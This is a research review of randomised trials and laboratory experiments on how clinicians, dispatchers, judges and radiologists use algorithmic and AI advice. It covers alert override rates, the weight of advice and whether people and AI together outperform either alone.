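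Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Going by the published figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. Those are large gains for a tool that only comments on what the clinician has written, but raters judged the care from clinicians' notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The raters also agreed only modestly (kappa scores of 0.22 to 0.29), whereas reviewers of drug alerts usually score above 0.79. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

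In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. Their answers may also reflect whether they got the medicine they wanted, since patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

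Penda tracked unheeded advice with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last answer on any section was still red. In the first month the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who did not. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and tried to get clinicians to act on more of them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and sent all clinicians with the tool their left-in-red rate and rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

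The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards, though the confidence intervals overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% and 6.8% to 18.3%). Coaching may explain the larger reduction, but Penda did not choose at random whom to coach, and during the first month it also rewrote the tool's instructions and cut its response time to under three seconds. Clinicians could also clear some red alerts by recording a missing detail, which improves the rate more than the care.

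Whether it is worth persuading clinicians to heed an alert depends on how well the alert identifies errors, and this varied by type. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour with the physicians' verdict on the same part of the visit:

| Part of the visit | Error rate, left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
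| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

In the table, treatments left in red were wrong about twice as often as treatments left in green, but a third of the green ones still contained an error. For tests, the error rate did not differ detectably by colour, so coaching clinicians to obey red alerts about tests would probably have helped little.

### Two deaths and what they can show

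Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two concerning deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The model, running silently, raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see, calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool, and the model repeatedly advised oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. That visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

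So neither death is a known override. Korom and colleagues say both could potentially have been prevented if clinicians had received the alerts and followed them, which is plausible, but nobody can tell whether the infant's clinician saw the warning. At a left-in-red rate of 20% to 40%, roughly 4,000 to 8,000 of the visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, but only three safety reports from that group concerned harm that the tool's advice would probably have prevented or reduced. Staff report only some of the harm they cause, so the true number is surely higher, but most unresolved alerts cannot have led to a serious injury.

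### The trial that followed patients for two weeks

Four days after that study ended, a second one began in the same network with a nearly identical version of the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 of them to the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it shows what happens when clinicians decide for themselves what to do with its advice.

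Six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly so, which makes 91.8% together. They considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow the other 23.2%. The panel then judged whether each response was justified:

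| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel judged 71.6% of responses unjustified, but that figure doesn't measure overrides alone, because two-thirds of those responses came from clinicians who had taken some of the advice. It judged 92% of outright refusals unjustified. With *p* = 0.92 in the loss formula, the refusals did net harm unless wrongly accepting an alert was at least about 12 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In chart reviews of drug alerts, overrides were unjustified this often only for the most severe interaction warnings at the Boston hospital.

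The panel's standard may have been strict, because it worked from records and could not see reasons that clinicians had not written down. Clinicians in the 2025 study complained that the tool recommended drugs they could not get locally, and that it flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Some red alerts also concern missing entries, such as vital signs, but an incomplete record does not always mean worse treatment.

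### Why 2.2% against 2.0% became an odds ratio of 0.77

Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not, so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

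The two results can differ because the groups attended different clinics. The researchers assigned clinicians to groups, not patients, and the clinicians' workplaces happened to be unevenly divided. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If clinics with many tool users also had patients who were more likely to get worse, the crude comparison would blame the tool for that. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows the effect:

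| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 3,000 | 72 (2.4%) | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) | 3,000 | 45 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 84 (2.1%) | 4,000 | 75 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but its users have more failures overall because three-quarters of them work where patients are sicker. Comparing results within each clinic is therefore fairer, and for the same reason the adjusted figure is the better guide to the Kenyan trial.

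The adjustment is also fragile. The trial recorded 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, so the adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

The trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Its planners chose a sample size that would probably detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions, it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, and would have needed more than 30,000 patients to detect that reliably. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

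An effect too small for this trial to detect might still matter. The central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda receives about 400,000 visits a year, so five per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, and the model cost four US cents per patient. The result doesn't establish that benefit, but it doesn't show that the advice was useless either.

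The low failure rate also explains how clinicians could refuse so much good advice without visible harm. If a red alert appeared in 35% of visits, as it did by the end of the 2025 study, and clinicians refused 23% of those alerts, about 380 patients in the tool group would be affected. If refusal doubled their risk of treatment failure from 2% to 4%, it would cause about eight extra failures among the group's 4,693 patients. Those failures would be worth preventing, but no trial of fewer than 10,000 patients could detect the difference.

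### Kidney alerts that were accurate and did not help

Two trials in American hospitals tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors recognise it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 2021 Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale reported one of them, which covered 6,030 patients in six hospitals. When a patient's creatinine met the standard definition of the condition, the software randomly determined whether the doctors saw a pop-up alert. Because the alert applied that definition, it was rarely wrong about the diagnosis.

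The condition worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days in 21.3% of cases with the alert and 20.9% without it. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% without it. These hospitals supplied only 765 of the patients, and changes in the care that the researchers tracked did not seem to explain the difference. Much of this gap may be due to chance, but it is too large to dismiss, given that hospitals tend to assume an accurate warning can do no harm.

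The alert identified a problem without recommending what to do about it, and no treatment reverses most cases of acute kidney injury. In the formula for the effect of advice, *b* was probably close to zero, so raising *s* by persuading more doctors to respond would not have saved many patients, even if every alert had been correct.

Wilson's group then tested a more specific alert, which named a drug the patient was taking that might be harming the kidneys. In the trial of 5,060 patients, published in 2023, doctors stopped such a drug within a day in 61.1% of cases with the alert and 55.9% without it. Patients' kidney injury worsened, or they received dialysis or died, in 23.1% of cases with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

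The alert thus changed about five decisions in every 100. More than half of the doctors would have stopped a drug anyway, and most of the rest carried on despite the warning. If those five extra decisions explain the whole fall of 2.2 percentage points in bad outcomes, stopping a drug must have prevented a bad outcome in about two cases out of five. That is implausibly high, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the trial's estimate.

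### Cardiac arrests over the telephone

A person whose heart stops needs chest compressions within minutes, so an emergency dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest from the caller's description can save a life by giving instructions. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and estimated the probability of an arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised the calls the model flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert in half of these calls, and the software suppressed it in the other half.

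Across 169,049 calls, the model identified 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests and dispatchers identified 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of dispatchers' suspected arrests. In the trial, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the alert did not speed up recognition or instructions for chest compressions.

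The trial had little room to show a benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a rise of ten percentage points in recognition, but it included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of them. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. The result is compatible with anything from a slight worsening to a gain of about seven points.

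At the unaided rate, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the group with alerts, but they missed 22. If that difference is real, the alerts led them to recognise about eight more arrests, and they would have recognised the other 22 if they had heeded every alert.

Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on an emergency response, which is 28 for each additional arrest recognised and a 2.7% increase in emergency dispatches. In most circumstances, missing an arrest is much more than 28 times as bad as a wasted journey, so on these figures dispatchers should have followed the alerts far more often, although the advice was usually wrong. The calculation would change if the extra journeys delayed ambulances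 to other emergencies. It also counts arrests recognised rather than lives saved, and many of these patients die even when the dispatcher acts at once.

The researchers blamed the result partly on poor compliance and regretted not training the dispatchers more. They also wanted a model that raised fewer false alerts. Either remedy might work, but dispatchers who learn that four in five alerts are false have good reason to doubt them, and training would have to explain why they should respond anyway.

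### A pretrial score before judges in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers have also randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, sees a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. The score combines nine facts about age and criminal history, and a local rule turns it into a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

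Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed 1,891 cases from the trial to compare decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the score and 24.5% with it. The judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for release, close to the rates that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in a different court.

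The analysis avoids the selective outcomes problem by calculating the change in total errors, which does not require knowing how the people who faced cash bail would have behaved if released. Suppose the judge alone releases 750 of 1,000 people, of whom 150 are arrested again and 600 are not. With the score, the judge releases 760 of another 1,000, of whom 145 are arrested again and 615 are not. Wrongful releases fall by five. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, each group contains about the same number who would not be arrested again if released. Releasing 15 more of them means demanding cash needlessly from about 15 fewer, so total errors fall by about 20.

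**Change in errors = change in wrongful releases − change in correct releases**

In the real data, showing the judge the score produced no detectable change in errors, measured by missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The judge agreed with the score slightly more often when shown it, but demanded cash from about 25% of people in both groups. Among cases where the score recommended cash, the researchers found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge choose the right ones to override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the null result that such scores are far from transforming criminal justice. But the net shift was fewer than six decisions in 100, so the trial could not have shown a large change in outcomes however good the score was.

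Evaluating the score alone is harder, because the selective outcomes problem applies again whenever the judge demanded cash from someone the score would have released. The researchers could calculate only a range of possible error rates. Even so, the score would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did. On missed court dates, the judge alone did better than the score if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. On new violent crime, the judge did better if it is at least 0.35 times as bad. The score did not clearly do better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

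These comparisons favour more lenient decisions, particularly when the outcome is rare. The score recommended cash for about 36% of people, but only 5% were arrested again for violence, so nearly all of those recommendations count as errors when violence is the only outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data covering about 40% of enrolled cases. Still, the judge's overrides in Dane County seem to have done no net harm, and following this score in every case would probably have made decisions worse.

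In Utah, by contrast, judges were stricter than the algorithmic advice. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests from a trial of the same score in four counties, where the local rule recommended release for about two-thirds of people. Judges decide online, without a hearing, from the charges, the officer's statement and whatever criminal history they look up. When they did not see the score, they demanded cash from 80% of the people whom the rule would have released. Seeing it reduced this to 72%.

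Whether that shift was an improvement depends on how much cash bail harms the defendant and what it prevents. The Public Safety Assessment predicts only what a person will do if released without bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know whether bail would change that behaviour. They distinguish people who would stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would keep from offending, those whom it would push into offending, and those who would offend regardless. They found that the more weight they gave to the harm of demanding cash, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the score than without it. When they gave that harm little weight, the advantage was often unclear.

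The Utah analysis relies on the assumption that the researchers saw everything the judges saw, including the officers' statements, which the researchers summarised with a language model. This is more credible than it would be in most courts because the judges never met the defendants. That also means the judges had little private information to justify overriding the score so often.

### When the comparison group has already learned from the advice

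People who work with an aid for months change how they decide, and this can distort a trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They distinguish the effect of seeing advice for the first time, the effect of growing used to it, and the effect on a person's unaided decisions once the advice is removed.

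The problem is most serious when the same person decides some cases with advice and others without it, as in Copenhagen, Dane County and the kidney trials. If alerts teach dispatchers which phrases suggest a cardiac arrest, they will also use that knowledge in calls without an alert, which improves the comparison group and makes the trial understate the benefit. Alert fatigue can make a trial overstate the benefit, because a doctor who sees warnings for half of the patients may read them, then stop reading once the hospital turns them on for everyone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* tested for such carry-over between the judge's cases and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

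Randomising clinicians instead of patients avoids much of this, but the Kenyan trial may still have had the problem because of the study before it. During that 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out, and the share of their visits in which its first answer on any section was red fell from 45% to 35%. The network employs little more than 100 clinical officers, so many of the trial's comparison group had probably used the tool for 11 weeks that spring. If the lessons lasted, the trial compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians it had partly trained.

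Wang and Baiocchi propose that some decision-makers should receive the advice throughout a trial and some never, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would show whether people pay less attention to the advice as they get used to it, and comparing former users with people who never had it would show what the former users had learned. The design needs many decision-makers, and a court with a handful of judges has too few.

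## Laboratory experiments on how much weight people give to advice

Trials in clinics and courts show whether advice changed the average result, but they rarely record what each person believed before seeing the advice. In laboratory experiments, a participant estimates something, sees the advice and estimates again. The researcher can then calculate how much the participant changed their estimate and, because the researcher knows the right answer, how much they should have changed it.

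### The best weight

Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

**Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

A planner who expects sales of 500 units, sees a forecast of 600 and settles on 530 has moved 30 of a possible 100 units toward the forecast, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate.

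How much weight the advice deserves depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose neither the person nor the aid is biased towards high or low estimates, and their errors are unrelated. Let *V*ₚ be the variance of the person's errors (their average squared size), *V*ₐ the variance of the aid's errors, and *w* the weight of advice. The final estimate mixes the two in the proportions 1 − *w* and *w*, so:

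**Variance of the final error = (1 − *w*)²*V*ₚ + *w*²*V*ₐ**

Raising *w* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − *w*)*V*ₚ + 2*wV*ₐ, equals zero, which gives:

**Best weight = *V*ₚ / (*V*ₚ + *V*ₐ)**

If the person's typical error is 2 and the aid's is 1, the variances are 4 and 1, and the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. Other weights give these results:

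| Weight of advice | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the advice) | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 (best) | 0.89 |
| 1 (copies the advice) | 1.00 |

A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 does much better than with no advice, but much worse than by copying it. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 beats copying, so people can improve on the advice without getting the weight exactly right.

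People may give an aid's advice a low weight because they misjudge its accuracy, not because they dislike computers. If someone wrongly believes that the aid's typical error is 3, the formula gives a weight of 4/13, or about 0.31. That person is combining the estimates sensibly, and correct information about the aid's record could fix the misjudgment.

The formula also changes when the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, as they may if both rely on the same facts. If their errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice would be exactly 1, because the person's estimate would add nothing to it. So an expert who beats the aid in some cases can still add nothing on average.

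### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for instance when predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The demand planners who reacted more strongly to an AI system's errors than to those of older software behaved similarly.

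This reaction can make forecasts much worse because every forecasting aid makes visible errors, and frequent users will see many of them. Someone who abandons the aid gives it a weight of 0, which in the example doubles the typical error from 1 to 2.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* and found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People who can make only small changes will keep the weight on the algorithm's forecast close to 1. In the example, a weight of 0.9 gives an error of 0.92, slightly better than copying the forecast.

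In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency. Across six experiments, lay people moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in the aversion experiments turned against a model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas appreciation describes how people treat advice from a source they have not seen make mistakes. Appreciation also weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes another proposal, that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves.

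People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to advice in general. In the example, someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.4 and an equally accurate human adviser a weight of 0.3 shows algorithm appreciation, but would do better by copying either of them.

Expertise may be the most important difference for hospitals and courts. In the same experiments, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI system. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of its advice as the session went on.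 The advice was always appropriate and nobody told them who had been right, so they can't have been reacting to visible mistakes. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling advice with a judgement one already trusts.

When the system advised on only some of the decisions, self-described experts accepted more of the advice they received, while people who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. The researchers chose at random when the system would give no advice, so better advice can't explain the change. Fewer interruptions may therefore help professionals even if the advice is no more accurate, as critics of drug alerts have long argued.

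Most experiments test novices rather than clinicians, judges or forecasters. Of the 22 papers on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 studied novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The radiologists gave the probability of each abnormality on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They had already seen the AI's results on 50 example patients and read how it compared with radiologists in earlier research.

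In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists each assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. This let the researchers compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the advice. They treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

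The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so the readings contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought them 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

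To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They worked with the odds that a finding is present:

**log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)**

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. For example, if a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20% (odds of 0.25) and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by four, the correct odds are 1, or a 50% chance. With a *b* of 0.26, the odds rise only to about 0.36, or a 26% chance, even if the radiologist gives full weight to their own reading.

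The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow, decide it is harmless, and then count the AI's 40% probability as fresh evidence of disease, even though the AI based it on the same shadow. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas the best use of the information would have lowered them.

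The researchers sorted the readings by what the AI's prediction would seem to imply if it were independent of the radiologist's own reading. The effects below are changes in the average distance from the specialists' verdict, in percentage points:

| What the prediction seemed to imply | Share of readings | Actual effect of seeing it | Effect if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change in the right direction, and not too large | 25.1% | 9.5 closer | 20.8 closer |
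| A change in the right direction, but too large | 52.4% | 3.2 further away | 1.0 closer |
| A change in the wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 further away | 8.5 closer |

The three actual effects, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel out. Combining the information correctly would have brought the average reading about 8 points closer to the specialists' verdict, cutting the average distance of about 22 points by roughly a third. That estimate relies on a statistical model of the best possible combination, and radiologists could probably not achieve all of the improvement in practice.

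The result suggests that increasing trust alone would not solve the problem. If radiologists gave the AI more weight but still counted the same evidence twice, they would gain more in the first group and make larger mistakes in the third. They would have to learn both how accurate the AI is and how much of the information in its prediction they already have.

Because few radiologists managed this, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the AI alone should decide nearly all cases. If it cost much more, radiologists should take part in about half, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI did best when it predicted a probability close to zero, and the radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain.

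Seeing AI predictions may also affect how radiologists use their other information. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that when radiologists did not see AI predictions, clinical history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw both the history and the predictions, the pattern reversed. Agarwal and colleagues found no such interaction on average, so the harm may be limited to certain cases.

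The AI's effect also varied widely between people. About 48% of the radiologists did better with it, and Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* reports that it hurt some others. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy. This fits the formula for the best weight, which requires people to know the size of their own errors.

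The study treated the five specialists' averaged opinion as the right answer, so a radiologist who noticed something all five missed would count as wrong. The conclusions held when the researchers defined the right answer in several other ways. The AI dates from 2019, and radiologists might respond differently to a newer one with a better reputation.

### Physicians with a language model

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4. Digital Rosh's *Doctors 74; Doctors+AI* reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model scored 90% working alone. Odabashian's *The Doctors Were Fine. The AI Was Excellent* notes that the physicians without GPT-4 could use Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and that the two groups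 were statistically tied.

The 14-point gap does not show that the physicians lost that much by overriding the model. They had to decide what to ask it, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case when it worked alone. A physician who asked a narrow question may never have seen the answer that scored 90%, and so could not have overridden it. The score also covered the reasoning behind the diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes out every consideration.

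Later results suggest that how advice reaches doctors matters. AI Consult, which checked notes automatically, reduced errors among clinicians in Kenya. Models have since become much stronger, so doctors who gave little weight to a system like the one Microsoft tested in 2026 would lose more than those in Goh's trial could have.

Combining doctors' and models' answers by a fixed rule avoids the question of how much weight a doctor will choose to give the model. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined physicians' and models' diagnoses were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Their errors were not closely correlated, so under the earlier formula both sets of answers deserved some weight. The study shows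 how much information physicians still add, but gives little evidence on whether a physician who sees a model's answer will use it well.

### When the combination falls short of the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

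The researchers used Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI alone was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). When the people alone were better, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46).

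The review illustrates this with an experiment that used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people who saw the advice closed 14 points of the 18-point gap between themselves and the AI. They lost the other four points by overriding it, less than a quarter of the loss suggested by comparing the AI with unaided people. On the birds, they would have lost 17 points by copying the AI. Telling people to trust the AI would therefore have helped slightly with the reviews and done serious damage with the birds, although the AI was equally accurate on both.

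Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. That is reasonable, but the comparison is also biased. It uses the higher of two measured scores as the standard, and which score is higher depends partly on luck. If the person, the AI and the combination were all equally good, the combination would still tend to look slightly worse than the standard, especially in small experiments.

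Tasks that required choosing from a fixed list showed losses (*g* = −0.27), and tasks that involved creating something showed a gain that could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were paid online workers with little at stake, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

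The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments and update the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Among the 171 effects that also included the AI's own performance, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The experiments hardly overlap with those in the earlier review, so the loss is not limited to older systems.

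Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Car-parts merchants divided the work similarly when they improved an algorithm's sales forecast but left the stock calculation to the software. The researchers treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some errors in the data probably remain.

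### Following advice that is wrong

Explanations are a common way to make people more willing to accept advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the overall gain was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

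If the two effects stayed the same, the same explanations would do net harm with an AI that was right in fewer than about 44% of cases. The explanations were equally persuasive whether the recommendation was good or bad, so they made the students more willing to follow the AI without helping them recognise its mistakes.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong when they could see the evidence. The physicians, recruited online, treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

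In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients given the drug and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Label "highly sensitive" | Label "barely sensitive" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
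| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

If the physicians in the first experiment had treated the "barely sensitive" patients as often as the others, about ten more of those 30 patients would have received the drug, and about five more would have recovered. The physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how many patients they treated, so asking them how much they trusted it would not have identified those it influenced most.

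The physicians in the first experiment had some excuse. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was, and the evidence from each patient was noisy. A physician who treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other would see recovery rates differ by at least 14 points about a third of the time by chance, so one who began with a reasonable belief in the labels could sensibly have kept some of it. The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. On average, they treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and chance would very rarely make a useless drug look as effective as they rated it.

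The physicians behaved much as members of the public had in the researchers' earlier work, but the disease was invented, so they could not use their medical knowledge. Experience may offer more protection when the illness is familiar. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced primary care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did, because they could check an explanation against their own knowledge.

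Training people to be sceptical may not be enough to stop them from following wrong advice. Patel, in a newsletter on medical AI, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half received correct ChatGPT suggestions for six cases, and half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians were free to ignore the suggestions, but the training did not prevent them from relying on the wrong ones.

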